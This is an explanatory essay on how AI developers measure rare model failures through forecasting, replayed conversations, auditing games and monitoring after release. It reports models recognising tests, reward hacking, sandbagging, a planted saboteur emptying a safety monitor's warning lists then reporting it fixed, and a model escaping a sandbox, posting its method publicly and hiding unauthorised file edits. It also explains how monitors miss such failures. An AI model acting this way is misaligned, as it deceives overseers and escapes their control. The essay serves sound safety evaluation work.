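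Counting bad answers is a slow way to measure an elicitation probability *p* of one in a million. If the model's probability for each token is visible, it is quicker to multiply these to get the probability of a whole answer. If a bad answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.25, *p* is 0.25<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a million. However, this counts only one exact wording, and a model could give the same bad answer in many others.

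Jones and colleagues convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A higher *p* gives a higher score. Let *Q* be the score that only one query in *n* reaches. When *n* is large, *Q* should roughly satisfy

log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

where *a* and *b* are constants. This comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For many random quantities, the share of cases above a high level shrinks by a constant factor each time the level rises by a fixed amount. If the scores behave this way, every tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the top score by the same amount.

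To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues find the straight line that best fits the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend it to larger values of *n*. (Solving the equation gives *Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. The paper has a minus sign before *b*, which is a slip.)

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a *p* of 1 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a *p* of 1 in 10,000. The forecasts in the last two rows of the table come from a line through these two points.

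| Number of queries | Highest *p* | −log *p* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | 4.1 | −1.41 |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no bad answers. She should still expect a set of 100,000 queries to include one that gets a bad answer about once in 60 attempts, but the forecast doesn't identify that query.

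Many small risks can also add up to a large one. If each of 100,000 queries has a *p* of 1 in 100,000, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will get a bad answer, even though none looks dangerous on its own.

### How good are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tried the method on four Claude models, using queries that asked for information the models should refuse to give. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared them with the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands.

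Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The method underestimated the highest *p* 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than just the top ten, did so 72 per cent of the time.

Another experiment used 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a company might write to turn a model into a sales or medical assistant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose between two actions, one of them bad, such as gaining more power or stopping people from switching it off. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad action were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 when none of the instructions in the test set had made the bad action the more likely choice, which is when a forecast is most useful. The questions were artificial and multiple-choice, and a model may act differently without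 a list of options.

All these forecasts assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Attackers break this assumption when they adjust their queries to whatever works, and so do ordinary users who find new uses for a model. A line fitted to only ten points also depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test set. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of queries, but they checked it only up to about a thousand times the size of the test because generating billions would cost too much.

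### Replaying real conversations

The simplest way to make test queries realistic is to take them from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this. Suppose a user asked ChatGPT to look up train times and then asked which train was cheapest. OpenAI keeps the conversation up to and including the second question, and replaces the old model's reply with one from the new model. Another language model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing the results of a search.

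The forecast for the new model is the share of replies that show each kind of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI can check this forecast by running the same grader on real replies.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data for this purpose. The team left out business customers and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts may not hold for those kinds of use.

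They registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 publicly, so that nobody could adjust them to fit the results. The first set dates from 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

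The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning says is untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
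| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first forecast correctly predicted that a problem would triple. The fourth predicted that a problem would halve, but it got worse. Across all the models, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

OpenAI already had a set of "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with these prompts on the kinds of misbehaviour that both cover. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the challenging prompts. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave the better estimate of the rate for six of nine kinds of misbehaviour.

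The simulation did less well against the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but slightly worse on average, so the study did not support its first hypothesis. Many rates hardly changed between the two models, which favours a prediction of no change. Developers most need to know about large changes before release, and the simulation was closer for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

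### The browser that served as a calculator

The last row of the table covers a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT during the period. When they simulated GPT-5.1's release in retrospect, an automated search of the replies found it, although nobody had written a test for it. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

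The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do the same thing was too low by a factor of 21. To find the cause of the largest errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the simulation. That difference explained most of the largest errors, and without it none would have exceeded a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation software ran the model differently from the software that serves users. They say they have since fixed this.

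Tools are harder to simulate. A programming assistant may read files, run commands and send network requests hundreds of times in one task, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff. They showed a third model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it which was real. If the imitation were perfect, the third model would pick the simulated run 50 per cent of the time. It did so 11.6 per cent of the time at first, and 49.5 per cent once the imitating model had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of past responses and read-only access to network services.

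Researchers outside OpenAI can't see its users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and were much worse for misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, which the old conversations rarely involve. Still, GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often in these conversations as in real use, even though they were well over a year older than the model.

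Replaying conversations can't reveal much about very rare failures. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of a million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion.

### Models that recognise tests

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result may be weak evidence of how it will behave with real users.

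Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the records from every group of ordinary tests, often because of their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". It misclassified only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests. The errors on real conversations apparently often occurred because a user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

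A model may recognise a test when asked without thinking about it while working, so the team also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was considering who might be checking its work. They found such signs in 62 to 76 per cent of the records from two groups of tests for misbehaviour, and in 0.12 per cent of real conversations. Such reasoning also seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in those tests than in replays.

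### Reaching rare events in stages

Very few people are over two metres tall, so a survey of 1,000 people might not include any. A researcher could instead estimate the share of people over 1.9 metres, find a large group of them, and measure what share of that group is over two metres. Multiplying the two shares gives an estimate of the share of all people who are over two metres.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, using a method called RARETRAP. They looked for replies of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste a lot of computing power, and for replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly.

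With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they started with 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 878 tokens. They kept the 100 prompts that had produced these and made small random changes to them, rejecting any change that brought the reply below 878 tokens, until they had a new set of 1,000. The longest tenth of the new replies had at least 1,719 tokens. They repeated the process from there, and the next threshold was 8,118. In the final set, 33.5 per cent of the replies reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is

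0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of purely random prompts would have produced only about one such reply, which is too few for a useful estimate.

It isn't obvious what counts as a "small change" to a prompt, since replacing one word can change the whole meaning. RARETRAP therefore starts with a list of 200 random numbers, which a fixed rule converts into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a second, smaller model. The method changes the numbers slightly and converts them again to produce a new prompt. Because the numbers come from a known distribution, every prompt has a definite probability.

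The resulting prompts are mostly meaningless strings of characters from several alphabets, which few users would type. As Eshra and colleagues point out, the rate of 1 in 3,000 therefore applies to such prompts, not to real use. The rate also depends on the second model. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano reached the 20,000-token limit on 54.5 per cent of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on 0.93 per cent of those built from another model's.

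The figures are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts. On one set of random prompts, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning ran past the limit every time, and Qwen3-14B did so about once in 250 times. In four cases, Eshra and colleagues also estimated the rate by ordinary random sampling, and the results agreed. They have not checked the method on much rarer behaviour.

RARETRAP also returns the prompts that caused the long replies, so a developer can see what went wrong. One DeepSeek model, given an unreadable string, wrote that it was confused and needed to stop, then continued for about 18,000 more tokens until it reached the limit.

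### A rate or an instance

Red-teaming is a search for failures, by people or by other models. Suppose a red team writes 500 prompts and five of them get dangerous answers. The developer can use those five to reproduce the failure and test a repair. But the team wrote its prompts to cause trouble, so the 1 per cent rate doesn't show whether real users will get such answers once in a thousand queries or once in a billion.

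Random sampling from real use gives a failure rate, but it may never produce an instance of a rare failure. A deliberate search can find such instances but doesn't show how often they occur. As Jones and colleagues point out, it can also turn up failures too rare to matter, or miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

How useful a failure rate is to a developer depends on who supplies the inputs. If they come from ordinary users, the rate gives a good idea of how many people will see the failure. But an attacker needs to find only one input that causes the failure and can then reuse it, so a low rate is little reassurance. OpenAI therefore still considers red-teaming necessary for the rare failures that its simulation can't measure.

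Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a failure happens only in conversations about medicines, which make up 1 per cent of the total. If a tester replays 100,000 of these and finds five failures, the rate is 1 in 20,000 among them and 1 in 2 million overall. Finding five failures by sampling all conversations would take about 10 million replays. However, the tester has to know beforehand which conversations are risky, and her estimate will exclude any failures outside that group.

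### What black-box tests cannot rule out

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) introduces a theorem with the example of a car maker that tests a self-driving car where it hardly ever snows, then sells it to someone who lives in the mountains. The theorem is about systems whose failures are triggered by conditions that are rare in testing but common in use.

If the trigger occurs in 1 of 100,000 test inputs, 10,000 random tests will all miss it about 90 per cent of the time. The theorem turns this into a limit on how accurately anyone can estimate the risk. It considers two models, one safe and one unsafe, that behave identically on every input without the trigger. The tester sees only inputs and outputs and doesn't know which model she has. Whatever method she uses, her average error for at least one of the two models will be no smaller than

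(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>

Here ε is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ is the share of inputs in real use that contain it, and *m* is the number of tests. *L* is how much more harm the unsafe model does on inputs with the trigger than on others, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose that the unsafe model fails only when the trigger is present, and always fails then, and that one real query in ten contains the trigger. The true failure rates are 0 for the safe model and 10 per cent for the unsafe one. With 10,000 tests and the same ε as before, the formula gives an error of at least 2.3 percentage points. There is about a 90 per cent chance that none of the tests contains the trigger, in which case both models produce the same results and the tester has to give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 0 would be 10 points too low for the unsafe model, while an estimate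 of 5 per cent would be off by 5 points for either model.

Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't always help. Srivastava shows that if the triggers are scattered at random among possible inputs, 10,000 well-chosen tests still have at most a 10 per cent chance of hitting one. But such triggers are, on average, as rare in real use as in testing, so they do less harm. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could also build a model whose trigger is easy to set off with a secret key but practically impossible for a black-box tester to find.

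The theorem is about the worst case, and Srivastava notes that it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. Real models may also be detectable without the trigger, for example if they behave slightly oddly on similar inputs. But the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained mostly on insecure code are fairly close to the theorem's unsafe model, since they rarely gave misaligned answers unless the prompt asked for Python code.

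A tester can get around this limit by replaying real conversations, so that the trigger is less rare in her tests. If one real conversation in ten contains the trigger, about one replay in ten will too, and a few dozen replays will almost certainly include it. This doesn't work if the trigger is new, such as a tool that users get only with the new model, or if the model can distinguish a replay from real use. A tester with access to the model's internals may also find signs of the trigger there, even when the model's answers look normal.

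## What can an audit of a trained model find?

An audit can find a defect that nobody wrote a test for, such as GPT-4o's flattery. But if the auditor finds nothing, her report can't show whether the model is sound or she missed a defect.

Researchers therefore test audits with auditing games. One group trains a model to behave badly in a particular way, and a second group investigates the model and tries to work out what the bad behaviour is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model that had a hidden aim of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its designers did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the aim.

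People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic gave the same game to an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which turn a model's internal activity into something readable. It won 13 per cent of the time, and often fixated on its first idea. When many agents worked in parallel and the system combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. The data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate how well it would do on a new one.

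Another of the company's agents held hundreds of conversations at once and drew out seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person then had to pick them out from many suspicious transcripts. We can expect the agent to find about 70 per cent of a model's natural defects only if those are as easy to find as planted ones.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench is a much larger set of games. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3, an open model. One version favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, another grows steadily more peppy as a conversation goes on, and another invents citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They also trained each model, in one of two ways, not to admit the behaviour when asked. This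 makes four models for each behaviour, or 56 in all.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten to be right. The researchers did this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. The investigator could also chat with the model in every run. The table shows six of the 13 sets of tools.

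| Added tool | How it works | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with a helper | The model continues a piece of raw text, outside any conversation | 58.0 |
| User sampling, with a helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The model continues an answer whose first words are already written | 51.6 |
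| Petri transcripts | The agent reads conversations from an earlier automated audit | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | Software shifts the model's activations in a direction linked to honest answers | 22.3 |

The "helper" is a second language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results. Without it, text completion, user sampling and prefilling did no better than plain chat.

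Petri is an automated auditor that Anthropic released as open-source software. It turns short written instructions into long conversations with the model under study, and scores them for worrying or bizarre behaviour. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), 111 such instructions were enough to draw deception, attempts to undermine oversight and other misbehaviour from a group of 14 leading models. Sheshadri's team ran 106 instructions on each AuditBench model and gave the investigator the 50 highest-scoring conversations. Most of the instructions set up dramatic chances for sabotage, which have little to do with inventing citations or becoming too peppy. (Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has since added 70 scenarios.)

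The overall scores average over large differences between behaviours. Four of the models defer to users who are wrong. The investigator identified this in 41 of 64 runs with the Petri transcripts and 17 with chat alone, probably because deference shows up more reliably over several turns. Four other models care strongly about animals and withhold information that could help someone harm animals. The investigator identified this in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but only 37 with the Petri transcripts. An auditor who used only chat, which had the better average, would have missed the deferential models most of the time.

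One behaviour was an interaction fault, in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. An investigator who doesn't mention Anthropic can chat for hours without seeing anything odd, and plain chat rarely found the fault. In user sampling, the investigator has the model write the user's side of the conversation. With a helper, this method found the fault in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies.

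### Where internal access helped

Five of the tools needed white-box access. Two were kinds of steering. The third was a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that revealed the toxic component in GPT-4o. The fourth was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The fifth was the logit lens, which shows which tokens score highest partway through the network's calculations.

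These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it. They made little difference to the rate on the corresponding models trained on demonstrations, and lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training.

The averages don't show some clear successes. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. Using chat alone, the investigator identified this in one of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, the investigator saw components connected with regulation and criticism of government, which prompted questions about AI policy and led to success in eight runs. With the activation oracle, the investigator succeeded in 14. But text completion and prefilling, which need no access to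 the model's internals, each led to success in 15 runs when used with a helper.

Internal access may still be valuable despite this result. None of the 13 sets of tools let the investigator search the training data, which had been important in Anthropic's earlier game. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game by Jordan Taylor and others, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than they could. A sandbagging model's answers look like honest mistakes, so there may be no sign of sandbagging in any single conversation.

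### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

Several tools produced good evidence that made no difference to the result, which Sheshadri's team calls the tool-to-agent gap. This happened partly because the investigator often didn't use a tool it had. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

Other tools misled the investigator. When it had Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and in half of those runs it used the questions to follow up on possible problems Petri had flagged, such as a desire for self-preservation. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on those too.

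Even with a strong clue, an investigator may miss the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed a component for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was closely related to the fault, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not try an impossible problem. The Petri summaries of the model that grew peppier explicitly described its rising enthusiasm, but the investigator called it sycophancy. Similarly, models in Anthropic's logic-bug trials found far more bugs when given the rule that the program broke.

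*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an automated auditor draws out of a model can depend on the background information the auditor receives.

### Knowing that there is something to find

An AuditBench investigator knows that its target has a hidden behaviour and gets ten guesses, only one of which has to be right. Someone who always guessed flattery, self-promotion, encouraging emotional attachment and agreeing with users who are wrong could score up to 29 per cent without questioning the model, because these common worries about chatbots are four of the 14 behaviours. An investigator using chat alone scored 35.5 per cent. Questioning the target did help, since the investigator found a concern for animals, which few people would guess, but some of its score probably came from guessing common worries.

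A company that audits a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. If its auditor lists ten suspicions about a sound model, staff may spend weeks checking them.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of narrow training leaves readable traces inside a model, which a defect that arose gradually during ordinary training might not. But the planted behaviours were harder to find in one respect, because the models were trained not to admit them, whereas nobody trained GPT-4o to hide its flattery.

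The investigator's success depended heavily on how researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it. On the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, it succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6 per cent on the easiest group. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a future model with a real defect would resemble, so the ranking in the table is a poor guide to which tool a company should buy.

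A stronger investigator would probably score higher. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used to conduct audits in 2026, was far better than earlier models at drawing out surprising behaviour.

### Three saboteurs among five models

A fairer game would include some models with nothing planted in them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, and two harmless versions for comparison. They ran a lighter form of Anthropic's usual audit, with about 2,100 conversations based on about 700 written instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

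He classified all five models correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model. In one conversation, a user asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model emptied the lists of warning signs that the monitor checked for, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

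On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two and nearly always recorded it in its notes on individual conversations, but the evidence was lost when the system combined thousands of conversations into one summary and a set of average scores. If 2,100 conversations average 2 out of 10 for bad behaviour, raising ten of them from 2 to 10 increases the average only to 2.04. Bowman found the saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

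The harmless models made this harder because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If they had behaved as well, the averages would have exposed all three saboteurs. On the other hand, the saboteurs didn't try to hide, and sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. Treutlein and colleagues say that a model that only made its work slightly worse would be much harder to catch. An auditor might have to compare the model's average performance with what it should achieve, which their automated auditor doesn't do effectively.

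### What audits found in 2026

Nobody planted the defects in a commercial model, so auditors have no list of known defects to compare their findings with. The best available check is to see which other defects people find after the audit.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a long report, called a system card, on tests of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The audit it describes consisted of 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios, most of them written by hand. An investigator model played out the scenarios, and a judge model scored the results for several dozen kinds of behaviour.

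Auditors can find more when they investigate without a fixed list of tests. In one case, a simulated user asked an early version of the model to break out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. A test written in advance might have recorded the escape but missed the posts. Similarly, in 2025 Anthropic's automated auditor found that Claude 4 models could drift into blissful spiritual talk, which probably nobody would have written a test for.

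The same system card also describes serious problems that testing missed. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent on the company's own systems, Anthropic ran about a dozen kinds of test over 24 hours. Anthropic found no sign of coherent harmful goals, but did find that the model sometimes made up steps in its work. Staff then used it widely, and a few dozen significant incidents followed. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, it stopped everyone's similar evaluations too, despite warnings to be careful. Another time it edited files it had no permission to edit, and kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic discovered the most worrying behaviour only by monitoring this internal use, before any general release.

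Anthropic gives several reasons why the problems were hard to find. The automated auditor finds it hard to fake the very long working sessions where much of the trouble occurred. Limiting the test to a small group of people also limited the variety of tasks. The worst behaviour was rare, so finding it would have taken many sessions. Auditors can improve their odds of finding such behaviour by choosing provocative scenarios, but only if one of them contains the trigger.

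In this case, internal access mainly helped researchers understand behaviour that monitoring had already found. When they examined the model's activations from the incidents, they found components linked to concealment and manipulation, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous.

In June, Anthropic announced that its audit of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model, had found a low level of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, published in September, describes a failure that the audit had missed. An outside organisation was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox when, in one of thousands of trials, the model used a compiler to read files outside the sandbox. The testers then searched their old records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same test, but they had not noticed it until they knew what to look for.

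Anthropic rates the incident as minor because neither model hid what it did or changed anything outside the test. One such event in thousands of trials is also consistent with a low overall level of misbehaviour. The company acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its own evaluations, caught this and other recent incidents. Its audit has few scenarios with several agents or very long tasks. It adds that some behaviours are too rare to describe well with any feasible number of investigations.

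Audits can also miss behaviours that occur every time their trigger is present. While reviewing the training of Mythos 5.1, staff noticed that some exercises presented a login screen without supplying a password, and so rewarded the model for guessing one. They tested for this behaviour with new exercises, and every Claude model then in production tried to get past the login screen in every trial. Staff thought to run this test only after manually reviewing training records.

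Once auditors know about a behaviour, they can measure how often it occurs. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

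Part of that improvement could come from recognising the test, since Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tentatively found that telling its twin, Fable 5.2, that one task was a benchmark cut cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. More realistic audits would help. When Anthropic gave Petri real instructions, tools and code, a judge model mistook its reward-hacking scenarios for real use 32.8 per cent of the time, up from 4.6 per cent. The change made less difference in the most dramatic scenarios, because the task itself was hard to believe.

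## What does monitoring after release find, and how late?

Monitoring after release covers real use at full scale, so it can find failures too rare to appear in a test. It also let OpenAI check its forecasts for GPT-5.4. But a monitor usually detects a failure only after it has happened to someone, and failures are hard to pick out when, for example, only 100 occur among 100 million conversations.

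### A hundred failures in a hundred million

Suppose an automatic monitor, perhaps another language model, reads all 100 million conversations, flags 99 per cent of the real failures, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the sound conversations. It will raise 99 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 1,000 will be real. At five minutes per alarm, one person would need over four working years to read them all.

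The monitor is very accurate, but only one conversation in a million contains a failure. For half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one in every million conversations without a failure.

Companies therefore add a slower, more careful second check that examines only what the first one flagged. Suppose it keeps 95 per cent of the real failures and 1 per cent of the false alarms.

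| Stage | Real failures | Sound conversations | Share that are real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| After the first check | 99 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| After the second check | 94 | about 1,000 | 9% |

The second check misses five more failures, but a person can now read all the remaining alarms in about 91 hours. That estimate assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If half of the first check's false alarms came from something that also causes false alarms in the second, such as crime fiction, about 50,500 false alarms would remain and only about 1 alarm in 540 would be real.

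Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of AI agents in this way. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a second stage removes false positives and leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. At that rate, they would need 22 weeks to read the alarms in the last row of the table, so they might not read about a failure until months after the monitor flagged it.

People make mistakes at this stage too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes human reviewers who dismissed correct warnings about flawed training exercises as false positives, so the exercises stayed in use longer. Reviewers can easily make this mistake if most warnings are false.

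Some monitors can stop an action before it happens. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced one for its tests. It blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking prevents the harm, but each false alarm interrupts somebody's work. With the figures above, a blocking monitor would wrongly interrupt 100,000 conversations to prevent 99 failures.

The 99 per cent detection rate also applies only to the kinds of failure that the monitor's designers had in mind. A monitor built to find dangerous medical advice could have checked every conversation with the flattering version of GPT-4o without flagging the flattery. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring flagged attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's outputs, and clearly dishonest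 behaviour in fewer than 1 in 500,000. Those rates don't include any misbehaviour that the monitor missed or that fitted none of its categories.

### The alarm that stopped in 2003

Monitoring systems can have defects too. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. It began in Ohio, where the power company FirstEnergy relied on software to alert its control room when equipment failed. Early that afternoon, the alarm software stopped working without any warning.

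The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut off, but no alarms appeared. The operators didn't know their information was out of date, and they trusted it so much that they discounted phone calls warning them about the state of their grid. Unprocessed events piled up, and within half an hour the server that ran the alarm software failed. A backup server took over, then failed as well. Hours passed before the operators worked out what was wrong and restarted the systems.

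Engineers at GE Energy, which made the software, spent about eight weeks finding the fault, with help from FirstEnergy and a consulting firm. They read through the alarm program's code, about a million lines. To reproduce the failure, they had to slow the system with deliberate delays while feeding it alarms. Two processes could write to the same data at once, which corrupted it and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The two writes had to come within milliseconds of each other, and the delays made that more likely.

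GE's Mike Unum told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours at customers' sites without this failure, and that he wasn't sure more testing would have revealed it. By the rule of three, that record puts the failure rate below about one per million hours. More than 100 utilities used the software, and 100 copies running all year total 876,000 hours. The record was therefore consistent with almost one such failure a year among GE's customers.

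Most of the three million hours were also on ordinary days. The fault occurred only with an unusual combination of events and alarms, which is probably more common when equipment is failing and many alarms arrive together. If so, the alarm software was most likely to stop when operators most needed it.

The software fault only partly explains the blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004) concludes that people could have prevented it, and mostly blames FirstEnergy's poor communications, inadequate training and failure to trim trees. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the council that set reliability standards for the grid, explicitly rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and points to the decisions of people and organisations. Operators might have noticed the problem in time if they had routinely checked that their alarms worked or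 taken worried phone calls seriously.

Silence in a control room can mean that the grid is healthy or that the alarm has failed. One precaution is to regularly give the monitor a known failure and check that it raises an alarm.

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic had a silent failure of this kind more recently. It uses automatic filters to detect and block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not work on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. The gap covered 133 million conversations.

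The cause was a setting meant only for Anthropic's staff, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). The setting turned off both blocking and logging, so the conversations reached none of the company's monitoring systems. If logging had stayed on, there would at least have been a list of suspicious conversations. Without one, anyone looking for misuse had to search the raw transcripts.

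When Anthropic did so, a Claude model flagged 1,197 conversations, or about 1 in 111,000. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Staff read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. The company acknowledged that the discovery made it more likely that it had other undetected problems. In its February 2026 risk report, published while the filters were off, it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

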